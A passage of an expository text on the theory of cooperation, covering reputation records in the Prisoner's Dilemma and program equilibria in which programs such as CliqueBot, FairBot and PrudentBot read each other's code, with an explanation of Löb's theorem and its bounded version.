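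When g ≤ l and k is at least 2, a similar rule sustains full cooperation in the conventional model if δ > l/(1 + l). This threshold is 1/2 in the running example, compared with 1/3 in the repeated game. The rule may no longer be the only one that works, and Heller and Mohlin suspect that some committed players could now undermine it. If such players defect mainly when they have rarely defected before, a partner with k recent defections is likely to cooperate. Normal players would then prefer to cooperate with that partner, so someone who always defects would benefit.

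### Seeing both sides of past meetings

If players see only actions, they can't tell cheats from punishers. Information about the other player in each past meeting might help. Heller and Mohlin consider three kinds of such information, again with samples of at least two meetings.

The least detailed kind of record shows only whether there was a conflict, meaning that at least one player defected. This resembles a market in which both sides complain and nobody can verify who was at fault. A meeting with a defector counts as a conflict whatever Alice does, so defecting adds a conflict to her record only if her partner cooperates. This makes her more willing to defect on likely defectors, even when g > l, and so makes punishment easier to sustain.

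But if Alice cheats Bob, the conflict also appears in Bob's record. Let r be the average number of later defections that one conflict in one player's record provokes. Each of them costs Alice 1 + l, so deterring her requires r to be at least g/(1 + l). Since every lone defection affects two records, it provokes 2r others, and this number must stay below 1. Both conditions can hold only if

g < (l + 1)/2.

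In the running example, r must be at least 0.25, so each defection provokes at least half a defection, which is sustainable. With the swapped numbers, r must be at least 2/3, so each defection provokes at least 4/3 others, and defection spreads until nearly everyone defects.

If players see both actions in each sampled meeting, they can distinguish Alice from Bob, but the threshold is the same because of what Carol infers from a lone defection. For each lone defection by a committed player, normal players respond with r of their own, which provoke r² more, and so on, for a total of r/(1 − r). This total exceeds 1 when r is above 1/2. With the swapped numbers it is at least 2, so at least two-thirds of lone defectors are normal players who were punishing someone and are likely to cooperate with Carol.

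Mutual defection, by contrast, usually involves at least one committed player. A partner who defected on a defector therefore looks more dangerous to Carol than one who defected on a cooperator, and she does best to defect on him. Players who expect this have less reason to defect on likely defectors, so the incentives behind the rule disappear.

In the previous section, players could work out a partner's standing from both actions in each past match, and cooperation worked for any g and l. Heller and Mohlin's result implies that players can't always work out standing from samples of past matches once some players are committed. Their model has no central record-keeper who updates labels. Clark and colleagues show that, without committed players, records can support any action that gives players strictly more than they can guarantee themselves, if a common rule updates each record from both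 players' actions.

The third kind of information supports cooperation in every Prisoner's Dilemma. Players see what a partner did when his opponent cooperated, but if his opponent defected, they see only that the opponent defected. Alice can therefore punish a defector without later partners holding it against her, and being cheated doesn't harm Bob's record. A lone defection then provokes only r others on average, where r can lie anywhere between g/(1 + l) and 1. Such an r exists in every game that meets the usual condition g < 1 + l.

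The table shows where cooperation is a perfect equilibrium outcome when players sample at least two meetings.

| Game | Own actions | Conflicts | Both actions | Actions against cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g below l and below (l + 1)/2, as in the running example (g = 0.5, l = 1) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| g above l but below (l + 1)/2, for example g = 0.4, l = 0.2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
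| g below l but above (l + 1)/2, for example g = 2.5, l = 3 | yes | no | no | yes |
| g above l and above (l + 1)/2, as with the swapped numbers (g = 1, l = 0.5) | no | no | no | yes |

In the third row, players do better if they see less about each meeting. The last column has a similar advantage over full information but is no easier to provide, because someone must still establish whether the other side cooperated before deciding what to show.

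### Records that count mistakes

Heller and Mohlin's players see a random sample of a partner's past actions. In *Indirect reciprocity with simple records* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020), they see the partner's current first-order record. Clark and colleagues argue that earlier approaches are not robust, because image scoring gives players weak incentives and standing depends too heavily on accurate information about other people. They propose tolerant trigger strategies instead, which forgive a limited number of defections.

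In the simplest version, a player is in good standing until her record shows K defections. Two players in good standing cooperate, and all other pairs defect. The record counts every defection, including punishments and mistakes. Clark and colleagues find that such strategies support some cooperation if a player gives up sufficiently less by cooperating with a cooperator than with a defector.

When lives are long and mistakes are rare, we can calculate how much smaller the loss must be. Let μ be the share of players in good standing. A player in good standing gets about μ per round, because she cooperates with that share of partners and gets 0 from the rest. With probability 1 − μ she meets someone in bad standing and has to punish him, which gives her another mark, so she gets a mark about every 1/(1 − μ) rounds. If she is one mark away from losing her standing, an extra mark makes her lose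 that many rounds of good standing, which reduces her total payoff by μ/(1 − μ).

A newcomer loses the same amount from an extra mark, but only if she lives long enough to use up all K marks. The probability of this equals the share of players in bad standing, 1 − μ, so the mark costs her about μ. The cost must be at least g for the newcomer, or she would cheat cooperators. It must be at most l for the player on her last mark, or she would refuse to punish. Since equality leaves them merely indifferent, strict incentives require

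g < μ < l/(1 + l).

The running example narrowly fails this test, since both limits are 1/2. If l were 2 instead of 1, up to two-thirds of players could be in good standing, and they would cooperate in at most 4/9 of all meetings.

Threading, the division of rounds into interleaved games, can do better. In the strict version, a player with one recorded defection loses good standing for the rest of that game. If x is the chance that a player survives until the next round of the same interleaved game, a clean record is worth x/(1 − x), which must lie between g and l, as in the previous section. With mistakes, x/(1 − x) also measures how far defection spreads, because a player in bad standing expects to play that many further rounds of the game and spoils the record of nearly every partner who punishes her. If x/(1 − x) is 1 or more, a few mistakes eventually ruin cooperation.

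This method therefore achieves near-complete cooperation only if g is below both l and 1. The running example satisfies this condition. If players survive each round with probability 0.9, they can use eight interleaved games, which makes x 0.43 and x/(1 − x) about 0.76. If one in a thousand intended cooperations goes wrong, about 0.3% of players are in bad standing at any time.

When g is above 1, this strategy fails even if l is very large. In *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, Clark and colleagues also examine strict equilibria in which two partners never play an equilibrium of their current meeting when another would be better for both. In games Clark and colleagues call severe, cooperation requires "supercooperators", players whose records require them to cooperate even with partners who will defect.

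In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) characterise all evolutionarily stable social norms, assuming that everyone agrees on each player's reputation but that actions or assessments can go wrong. A norm specifies how to treat people with each reputation and how to update reputations afterwards. It is evolutionarily stable if a small group with another strategy cannot displace it. Their conditions reproduce the "leading eight", a set of cooperative norms identified in earlier work, and extend to more kinds of error.

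### Records that players can edit

A player with a bad record may also be able to change it. Pei gives the example of restaurants that bribe customers to remove negative reviews from Yelp. In his model, a player can't invent entries, but she can erase the entry from each round before others see it, and the record doesn't show that anything is missing.

This makes punishment ineffective. A player can always defect, erase the entry and keep the record she had, so her prospects never get worse on average. She cooperates only if a good entry will improve them. Once her prospects are as good as they can be, no further reward is possible, so she always defects.

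A player's prospects can improve only a limited number of times. Suppose that, in the running example, she values the next round 0.9 times as much as the current one, even if she is sure to survive. Her future payoffs are then never worth more than 1.5/(1 − 0.9) = 15. Each time she cooperates, she gives up at least 0.5 now, so her prospects must improve by at least 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. She can therefore cooperate at most 27 times on average, however long she lives. If lives last 1,000 rounds, she cooperates in less than 3% of rounds.

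Longer lives thus reduce cooperation because players spend more of their lives with nothing left to earn. In the repeated game, longer relationships make players value the future more, and Pei's players also become somewhat more patient when they expect to survive. But if their underlying impatience is fixed, this added patience is limited, while the number of rounds without incentives keeps growing. Greater patience can partly offset the effect, but Pei proves that cooperation stays below a fixed limit for any combination of patience and lifespan. In the running example, his formula gives a limit of 95% for players who can erase entries.

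The same logic explains why erasing entries reverses the condition on g and l. Players with the best prospects always defect, so rewarding them means cooperating with known defectors. Compared with defecting, this lowers a player's payoff by l, while cooperating with a cooperator lowers it by g. If g ≤ l, anyone willing to cooperate with a known defector is also willing to cooperate with everybody else. Players with the best records are therefore treated no better than those with the worst, so players have no reason to earn the best records.

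If g > l, a player gives up less by cooperating with a known defector than with a cooperator, so junior players can reward seniors, who have cooperated at least once. Take the swapped numbers, g = 1 and l = 0.5, and suppose players value the next round 0.95 times as much as the current one if they survive. When lives last ten rounds on average, Pei's equations imply that about 11% of players are juniors, who always cooperate with seniors and cooperate with each other about 18% of the time. Seniors never cooperate, so players cooperate only about 10% of the time overall.

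With lives of 100 rounds, only about 1% of players would be juniors under the same strategy. A senior would meet a junior once every hundred rounds and get 2 each time, an average of 0.02 per round. Discounted at these players' rate, this is worth about 0.32 in total. A junior would have to give up 0.5 to become a senior, so she defects and the arrangement breaks down.

Pei's results still hold if erasing an entry slightly lowers a player's payoff, but they can change if the record shows when each entry was made, because gaps then become visible. He suggests that platforms delete old reviews, for example by showing only the average rating of the last six months. A seller who earned good reviews long ago would then need new ones. Showing only the latest K reviews would not help, since a seller who erases every new review keeps the same K on display.

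## Theorems on programs that recognise copies of themselves

Committed players, mistakes and erased entries all make a partner's record harder to interpret, but players do not need a record if they act through programs that can read each other's code.

### The program game

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives the example of two programmers who each decide whether to open some of their disk space to public use. Their choice is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which sharing counts as cooperating. Each programmer submits a program to choose for them, and a computer runs both programs.

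More generally, take any base game for two players. Alice submits a program P and Bob submits a program Q, neither knowing the other's choice. Let P(Q) be the action that P outputs after reading Q. The players then receive the payoffs of the base game:

- Alice gets u₁(P(Q), Q(P)).
- Bob gets u₂(P(Q), Q(P)).

If a program outputs probabilities instead of a definite action, the payoffs are expected payoffs. The pair (P, Q) is a program equilibrium if no other program would give Alice more against Q, and no other program would give Bob more against P. Alice's choice of program can affect Bob's action because Q may respond to a change in P, whereas her choice of action in the base game has no effect on his.

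A program that recognises its copies needs access to its own code. At first this looks impossible, since a program that contained a full quotation of itself would also have to contain a quotation of the quotation, and so on. Tennenholtz avoids the problem with a built-in keyword that stands for the text of the program in which it occurs. But an ordinary program can do without the keyword. Take this template:

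*Put the quoted text into its own gap, in quotation marks. If the result is the same as the opponent's code, cooperate; otherwise defect. The quoted text is: ___*

A program can obtain its own source code by a technique programmers call quining. The program contains a template of its code with one gap, and a quotation of that template fills the gap. When the program runs, it inserts the quotation into the template's gap, which reconstructs its complete code. Kleene's recursion theorem, a result in computability theory, guarantees that this works for any computable task that refers to the program's own code.

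A program must also choose an action against every opponent, or the payoffs are undefined. Tennenholtz's language has no loops, so every valid program stops. Anyone who submits an invalid program gets less than the worst payoff in the base game. A program without loops can still recognise a copy of itself, because that takes only one comparison of two texts. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) allows arbitrary programs but reduces a player's payoff by a tiny proportion, for example one part in a trillion, for each step the player's program runs. In games where no payoff is negative, a player whose program never stops gets 0.

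### CliqueBot

In pseudocode, CliqueBot looks like this:

```
CliqueBot(opponent_code):
    if opponent_code == my_code:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

Two copies of CliqueBot are a program equilibrium of the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. If Alice submits any other program, Bob's CliqueBot defects, and she gets −x·l, where x is the probability that her program cooperates. This is at most 0, whereas she gets 1 if she submits CliqueBot.

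This proof does not use the gain g. Alice would get 1 + g if she defected while Bob cooperated, but CliqueBot cooperates only with a program that also cooperates. The equilibrium therefore exists for every g and l, whereas many results on first-order records depend on which of the two is larger.

Several authors proposed this program separately. Preston McAfee described it in a 1984 technical report on computability in economic decisions, and Howard (1988) described it in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Both used quining. Ariel Rubinstein treated the same setting in his 1998 book *Modeling Bounded Rationality*. Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium", defined the permitted programs by a formal grammar and proved a general theorem about them. He mentions that Howard and the philosopher Peter Danielson had already discussed conditional moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma.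 Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it further.

### The folk theorem for programs

Tennenholtz's theorem extends the idea to all finite games. Choose any strategy for each player, possibly a random one, such that everyone gets at least her minmax payoff. Then there is a program equilibrium in which the players use exactly these strategies. The proof generalises CliqueBot:

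```
if opponent_code == my_code:
    play my part of the plan
else:
    hold the opponent to her minmax payoff
```

Both players submit the same text, which contains each player's part of the plan. Each program checks which player it is acting for. If Alice changes her text, Bob's program holds her to her minmax payoff, which is no more than the plan would have given her.

Conversely, in a program equilibrium of a two-player game, neither player can get less than her minmax payoff, because she could submit a program that ignores the opponent's code and plays the strategy that guarantees her this amount. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that program always defects.

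As in the repeated game, the outcomes can be very unequal. In the running example, the plan might be that Alice always cooperates while Bob defects with probability 0.4. Alice then averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and Bob averages 0.6 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.2. Alice still does better by following the plan, because she gets at most 0 if she submits any other program.

Tennenholtz notes the similarity to the folk theorem for repeated games. In a repeated game, the later loss from cheating has to outweigh the immediate gain, which requires a δ of at least 0.99 if g = 100 and l is larger than g. Bob's program responds in the same round, so cheating brings no immediate gain and patience does not matter.

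The threat is also easier to make credible. A program will punish even when this lowers its owner's payoff, because the owner can no longer replace it. Tennenholtz's construction therefore works for any number of players, without the extra condition that Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem requires for more than two.

Programs can sometimes punish more harshly than players of a repeated game. In Fortnow's equilibrium, a program that meets an unfamiliar opponent runs the opponent's code and then makes the reply that is worst for the opponent. In repeated matching pennies, with a payoff of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, a player can guarantee an average of 1/2 by tossing a fair coin. Fortnow's programs can't toss coins while they run, so running an opponent's code reveals its move and allows the punishing program to hold it to 0. This harsher punishment makes even more unequal outcomes possible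 in equilibrium.

### Commitment devices and joint lotteries

Tennenholtz's programs randomise independently of each other, which excludes some outcomes that players of a repeated game can reach by taking turns. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which two players can each fight for a prize or give it up. If only one fights, she gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both fight, each gets 2, and if both give it up, each gets 0. By taking turns they could average 5 each. If they randomise independently, the best equal payoff is 3.125, which they reach when each fights with probability 5/8. This is less than 5 because both fight in 39% of cases and both give up the prize in 14%.

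To get 5 each in a single round, the players need a lottery that neither can rig. Kalai and colleagues construct one in a more general model, in which players choose commitment devices. A device can be a lawyer, a contract, a newspaper advertisement or a program, as long as it gives a definite action against every device the other player might choose. It responds to the other device and not to the resulting action, which avoids circularity. Suppose two shops each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut the competitor by $50. If they mean the competitor's final price, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. If they mean the competitor's advertised price, both charge $450.

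For the lottery, each player submits a plan, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the plans match, the devices add the two numbers and keep the fractional part of the sum. If Alice submits 0.7 and Bob submits 0.6, the result is 0.3. Under one possible plan, Alice fights alone if the result is below 0.5 and Bob fights alone otherwise. As long as Bob draws his number uniformly, all results are equally likely whatever number Alice submits, so she can't improve her odds. If the plans differ, both players take their fallback actions. In this game both fight, so a player who changes the plan gets at most 2.

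In some games, a punishment works only if the other player can't predict it. Players then draw the fallback action at random before they submit it, and no permitted device can respond to that action.

A single set of such devices is enough to achieve in equilibrium every payoff pair that the players could reach by randomising jointly, provided each gets at least her minmax payoff. These are the payoffs in the folk theorem for repeated games. An exact result generally requires infinitely many devices, but a finite set is enough for all lotteries whose probabilities are multiples of 1/n, for a given n. Fortnow points out that the same technique works for Tennenholtz's programs if players can choose their programs at random.

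Joint lotteries add little in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If g < 1 + l, at least one player always cooperates in every efficient outcome, so at most one player has to randomise.

### Contracts that refer to each other

Kalai and colleagues describe a device only by its responses, without asking how the players would write it down. Peters and Szentes (2012), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, require contracts to be written in a formal language. Every text in such a language has a unique number, its Gödel code. A contract can therefore refer to other contracts by their codes, and it specifies an action for every code that the other player's contract might have.

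According to Fortnow, these contracts can express conditions that no computer could check in general, such as whether a given program ever halts. The theorem is thus about which contracts players can state, and a court or computer might be unable to carry out some of them. Celik and Peters, in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, contrast this approach with other models that avoid an infinite regress by restricting the available contracts.

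If players have no private information, Peters and Szentes again obtain a folk theorem. With private information, their contracts generally support fewer outcomes than a central designer of the rules could achieve. Conditional commitments can still help players use what they know. In an example by Kalai and colleagues, a treasure is equally likely to be at Alice's home, at Bob's home or at a third place. Each player knows only whether the treasure is at their own home, they can't talk, and digging takes two people. Without commitments, they can find the treasure at most two-thirds of the time.

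Suppose each player can choose a stubborn or a flexible device. A stubborn device keeps its owner at home. A flexible device sends its owner to the partner's home if the partner's device is stubborn, and to the third place if that device is also flexible. If each player chooses the stubborn device when the treasure is at their own home and the flexible device otherwise, they always meet at the treasure.

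### Small differences in the code

If Bob's version of CliqueBot contains one extra space, the texts differ and both programs defect, even though both players intended to cooperate. Suppose there are ten equally natural ways to write the program and each player picks one at random. Their programs match one time in ten, so each player's average payoff is 0.1 instead of 1. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) considers the equilibrium fragile and unlikely to occur in practice. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, calls the equilibria in Tennenholtz's folk theorem "very brittle".

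The players could agree on a text beforehand. Kalai and colleagues compare them to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with many contract forms. The sale goes through only if both sign the same form, but they will probably manage this if they can talk first, even though nothing they say is binding. A published standard could do the same for a whole community, but it would not help strangers from communities with different standards.

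A program could also ignore differences that don't matter. Nakayama generalises Howard's program to a "kinship-recognizing program", which cooperates with similar programs as well as exact copies. The definition is circular because such a program has to recognise others of its kind, but Nakayama proves with a recursion theorem that these programs exist.

A program could treat another as kin if their texts are identical once all spaces are removed. An extra space would then not stop it from recognising a copy of itself. However, the rule must not let a cheating program pass as kin. In a language such as Python, where indentation affects what a program does, two programs that behave differently could have the same text once spaces are removed.

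No algorithm can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave alike. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) explains that devices that respond to another device's identity avoid circularity but can't reliably cooperate with different devices that would make the same decisions. FairBot and grounded FairBot, covered in the next two sections, instead respond to what the opponent will do.

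### Choosing among the equilibria

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium of the program game. If Bob submits AlwaysDefect, a program that ignores its input and defects, Alice can't get more than 0 with any program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that every Nash equilibrium of the base game in which nobody randomises remains an equilibrium if each player submits a program that always plays their equilibrium action. The folk theorem for programs therefore predicts no more about which outcome will occur than the one for repeated games.

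There are still reasons to prefer CliqueBot to AlwaysDefect. Kalai and colleagues describe a divorce in which each spouse can hire a flexible or a tough lawyer, or act without one. A flexible lawyer, like CliqueBot, cooperates only with its own kind, while a tough one, like AlwaysDefect, never cooperates. If the payoffs are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma, hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives and sometimes better. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, but neither spouse has a good reason to choose it.

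This argument depends on the short list of options. If players can submit any program, Bob might submit one that cooperates only with AlwaysDefect. Alice would then get 1.5 with AlwaysDefect and 0 with CliqueBot. Bob has no obvious reason to do this, but the possibility means that CliqueBot is no longer at least as good as AlwaysDefect against every opponent.

Cooperation can also spread if successful programs become more common. Suppose a share x of a large population uses CliqueBot and the rest use AlwaysDefect. CliqueBot earns x on average and AlwaysDefect earns 0, so CliqueBot spreads even from a share of 1%. Duclaux and colleagues show that cooperation can prevail under replicator dynamics, a standard model in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common.

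But the same process also protects whichever clique is already established. Suppose 99% of players use a program that cooperates with its copies only half the time, at random, and defects on all others. It earns 0.375 against a copy, or about 0.37 on average. Everyone would earn more if all players used CliqueBot, but when only 1% use it, it earns an average of 0.01 and dies out.

A designer of the available devices could try to exclude bad equilibria. Kalai and colleagues suggest looking for sets of devices that lead only to efficient or fair outcomes. Xiong's *Commitment Design* (2018), a draft marked as preliminary and incomplete, claims to prove that a suitable commitment protocol can always achieve efficiency. The outcome then depends on having a designer with suitable aims as well as on visible code.

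### Guaranteeing the code

CliqueBot protects Alice only if the code Bob shows is the code that runs. Otherwise, he could display CliqueBot, run AlwaysDefect and get 1.5. Alice could do the same, so neither would learn anything from the displayed code and both would defect. The players need somebody or something to guarantee that the displayed code is what runs. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has no such guarantor, so the program game is a different game.

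This objection is correct, but it also applies to the repeated game, which adds future rounds to the Prisoner's Dilemma. How much the guarantor has to do matters more. Tennenholtz describes the computer as only a tool for running the programs and says it doesn't need the authority to carry out their choices. But if Alice could ignore her program's output, she would defect once she knew that Bob's program cooperates. The guarantor must therefore ensure that the displayed code runs and that its output is binding. Unlike a court, it doesn't have to know the payoffs, find out who cheated or decide on a penalty.

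The guarantor also doesn't have to force anyone to take part. Kalai and colleagues require their devices to be voluntary, so each player can still choose an action unconditionally, and the other player's device can't respond to that choice. They leave open whether the devices would come from an outside body or from the players themselves. In the example of the two shops, they suggest that the newspaper or a legal body could check that the advertisements lead to definite prices. Smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain, are a more recent way to make published code binding.

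Economists disagree about what commitments can achieve if the other side can't observe them. As Kalai and colleagues recount, Katz and Shapiro argued in 1985 that hiring an agent in secret can't really change the equilibrium. Fershtman and Kalai argued in 1993 that it can change payoffs drastically if one considers only perfect equilibria.

An imperfect guarantee can be enough. Suppose an inspection detects a swapped program with probability d, in which case Alice's program defects. If Bob swaps his program, he gets 1 + g with probability 1 − d and 0 otherwise. Swapping therefore does not pay if

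(1 − d)(1 + g) ≤ 1, or d ≥ g/(1 + g).

In the running example, d must be at least 1/3, which is also the threshold for δ in the repeated game. A one-in-three chance that the inspection catches Bob deters him as much as a one-in-three chance of meeting Alice again.

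## Theorems on programs that prove things about each other

CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself. To cooperate with unfamiliar programs, a program must work out what their code will do, for example by looking for a mathematical proof.

### FairBot

FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, define it like this:

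```
FairBot(opponent_code):
    if PA proves "the opponent cooperates with FairBot":
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

PA stands for Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers together with the rules of logic. It can express statements about programs, because we can encode every program as a number and every computation step as an operation on numbers. FairBot refers to its own code by quining. Suppose for now that it can search all proofs, however long.

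CooperateBot and DefectBot, another name for AlwaysDefect, both ignore their input. CooperateBot always cooperates, and a short proof shows this, so FairBot cooperates too. DefectBot never cooperates, and PA has no proof that it does, so FairBot defects.

No opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent will too, and PA is sound, which means that everything it proves is true. The guarantee depends on this soundness. Suppose a faulty FairBot used PA together with the false axiom that PA contains a contradiction, and faced an opponent that cooperates if PA contains a contradiction and defects otherwise. The opponent would defect, but the faulty FairBot would prove that it cooperates, and so would cooperate with it.

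Two FairBots with a very high limit on proof length cooperate with each other. Vladimir Slepnev first showed this in an unpublished draft, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The result is hard to predict because each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Neither has an instruction to go first, so it seems that both searches must fail and both programs defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and all of them got it wrong at first.

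### Löb's theorem

Write □P for "PA has a proof of P". Löb's theorem is:

If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

In symbols, □(□P → P) → □P.

The condition □P → P means that if PA proves P, then P is true. This holds for every P because PA is sound, but by Löb's theorem, PA can prove the condition only when it can also prove P itself. When P is 0 = 1, the condition amounts to the claim that PA has no proof of 0 = 1, which means that PA is consistent. If PA proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

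The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself, much as a quine does. Ψ is equivalent to □Ψ → P, or "if this sentence has a proof, then P". Suppose PA proves □P → P. It can then reason as follows:

1. If Ψ has a proof, then so does □Ψ → P, because the two are equivalent. Checking the proof of Ψ also yields a proof of □Ψ. Together they give a proof of P. Hence □Ψ → □P.
2. By assumption, □P → P. Hence □Ψ → P.
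3. The last statement is equivalent to Ψ, so this is a proof of Ψ.
4. Since Ψ has a proof, step 2 gives P.

Now take two FairBots, which may have different code. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The proof by Barasz and colleagues has five lines, all of which PA can prove:

1. □A → B and □B → A.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B).
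3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. A and B.

The first line comes from the code, since each FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. The second line combines the two halves of the first. The third holds because a proof of "A and B" gives a proof of each part. The fourth follows from the second and third, and has the form □P → P, where P is "A and B". Löb's theorem then gives the fifth, so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate.

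FairBot treats cooperation and defection differently, even though mutual defection also seemed consistent with its code. A proof that both programs will cooperate makes them cooperate, but a proof that both will defect would not be why they defect.

Two FairBots also form a program equilibrium. If Bob submits FairBot, Alice can't get 1.5, because no program can exploit FairBot. The most she can get is 1, from mutual cooperation, and she already gets that by submitting FairBot. As with CliqueBot, this holds for every g and l and doesn't require the players to be patient.

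Unlike two versions of CliqueBot, two FairBots can cooperate even if their owners wrote them in different programming languages. They can also use different proof systems, as long as both include a common core strong enough for the argument above. Barasz and colleagues point out that the two systems may even contradict each other. One of their examples uses the false axiom from the faulty FairBot, so this flexibility can make a FairBot unsafe.

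### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 1, although it could get 1.5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues argue against regarding this as decent behaviour, using the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, where it might cause an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. The payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus is a CooperateBot, yet nobody thinks the host should repay it by infecting friends. Many things that can't respond to what we do are CooperateBots in this sense.

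Their alternative, PrudentBot, adds a second check:

```
PrudentBot(opponent_code):
    if PA proves "the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot"
       and PA+1 proves "the opponent defects on DefectBot":
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

PA+1 is PA with one more axiom, that PA is consistent. PrudentBot is as safe as FairBot because it also needs a proof that the opponent will cooperate before it cooperates. Unlike FairBot, it refuses to cooperate with any program that would cooperate with DefectBot.

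PrudentBot judges an opponent partly by how it would treat a third party, much as Carol judges Alice by how she treated Bob. The rule resembles Wolitzky's version of standing, in which a player who fails to punish someone in bad standing falls into bad standing herself. But Carol needs a record of a past meeting, while PrudentBot works out from the opponent's code what it would do in a meeting that may never happen.

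A program can't get the same results without checking how its opponent treats a third party. Suppose a program's action depends only on what PA can prove about the opponent's action towards it, and PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot. FairBot then finds this proof and cooperates, which PA can also prove. PA can prove that CooperateBot cooperates too. The program's checks therefore can't distinguish the two opponents, so it must also cooperate with CooperateBot. First-order records have a similar limitation, because a list of Alice's defections doesn't show which were punishments and which were cheating.

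The table shows what the four programs do against one another. C means cooperate and D means defect, with the row program's action first. The number is the row player's payoff in the running example.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | CC, 1 | CD, −1 | CC, 1 | CD, −1 |
| DefectBot | DC, 1.5 | DD, 0 | DD, 0 | DD, 0 |
| FairBot | CC, 1 | DD, 0 | CC, 1 | CC, 1 |
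| PrudentBot | DC, 1.5 | DD, 0 | CC, 1 | CC, 1 |

PrudentBot needs the stronger system, PA+1, to cooperate with FairBot or with a copy of itself. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof in PA that DefectBot cooperates. PrudentBot's second check must therefore prove that PA doesn't prove this. PA can refute the claim that DefectBot cooperates, so a proof of it would make PA inconsistent. The check thus relies on the consistency of PA, which PA can't prove but PA+1 assumes. Once the check succeeds, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot exactly if PA proves that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot, and the Löb argument applies as before.

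If PrudentBot used PA for both checks, it would defect against its own copy. Using PA+1 for both would not help, because PrudentBot's first search would then run in PA+1, and only a system that assumes PA+1 is consistent could prove that this search fails against DefectBot. The second check must therefore use a stronger system than the first.

PrudentBot does at least as well as the other three programs against every opponent in the table, but this result depends on which opponents are included. A program that cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot would cooperate with FairBot and defect on PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues show that for any two programs of this kind that ever act differently, some third program cooperates with the first and defects on the second, so no program is best against every opponent. They argue that programs designed to punish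 PrudentBot for its good choices are unlikely to arise naturally, but they do not formalize this argument.

These programs also solve a narrower problem than the folk theorem for programs, which covers a wide range of outcomes. In a game with several good outcomes, such as one where the players prefer different ways of sharing a prize, programs like FairBot would still need to look for the same outcome, and Barasz and colleagues leave open how to arrange that.

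### Limits on proof length

A program that searches through all proofs never stops if it doesn't find one. Barasz and colleagues therefore treat their programs as logical formulas, which are true or false even when no search could settle which. An ordinary computer program can then work out how any two of these programs will act, as two of the researchers demonstrated. Barasz and colleagues also claimed, but did not prove, that versions with limited searches would give the same results with the right parameters.

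DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is a version of FairBot with a limit on proof length. It checks every text of up to k characters and cooperates if one of them is a valid proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. With k = 10, it defects even against CooperateBot, one of the simplest opponents, because no proof fits into ten characters.

The limit also seems to strengthen the case for mutual defection. If each program has to prove that the other proves that the first proves something, and so on, the chain will not fit into any fixed number of characters. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DupocBots would do. After about five minutes of small-group discussion, around 95% expected them to defect.

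Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited proofs that shows why they cooperate. Write □ₙP for "P has a proof of at most n characters". Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a limit that grows fast enough with k. If the proof system proves

□f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k,

then it also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. In the case of two DupocBots, p(k) is the statement that they cooperate with each other and f(k) is k itself. If a proof of at most k characters exists, both find it and cooperate, so the condition holds.

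The self-referring sentence Ψ replaces the endless chain, so the proof stays short. The proof has to mention the limit k, but a number takes few characters to write. One billion, for example, has 30 digits in binary. Raising the limit to a billion gives each program a billion characters to work with but makes the required proof only slightly longer, so the proof fits once the limit is large enough. The theorem guarantees that such a limit exists but does not give its value.

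Two programs can cooperate even if their code and limits differ. Critch calls a program G-fair if it provably cooperates whenever there is a proof within its limit that the opponent cooperates. The limit includes an allowance, G, that increases with the length of the opponent's code. Any two G-fair programs cooperate with each other if their limits are high enough and G grows fast enough. Bob's program can therefore cooperate with Alice's even if she has never seen it, as long as both programs meet these conditions.

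The opponent must also cooperate in a way that DupocBot can verify. If the opponent's code is so tangled that no short proof shows what it does, DupocBot defects, even if the opponent would have cooperated. Critch and colleagues see an advantage in this, because it rewards people for writing programs that others can understand.

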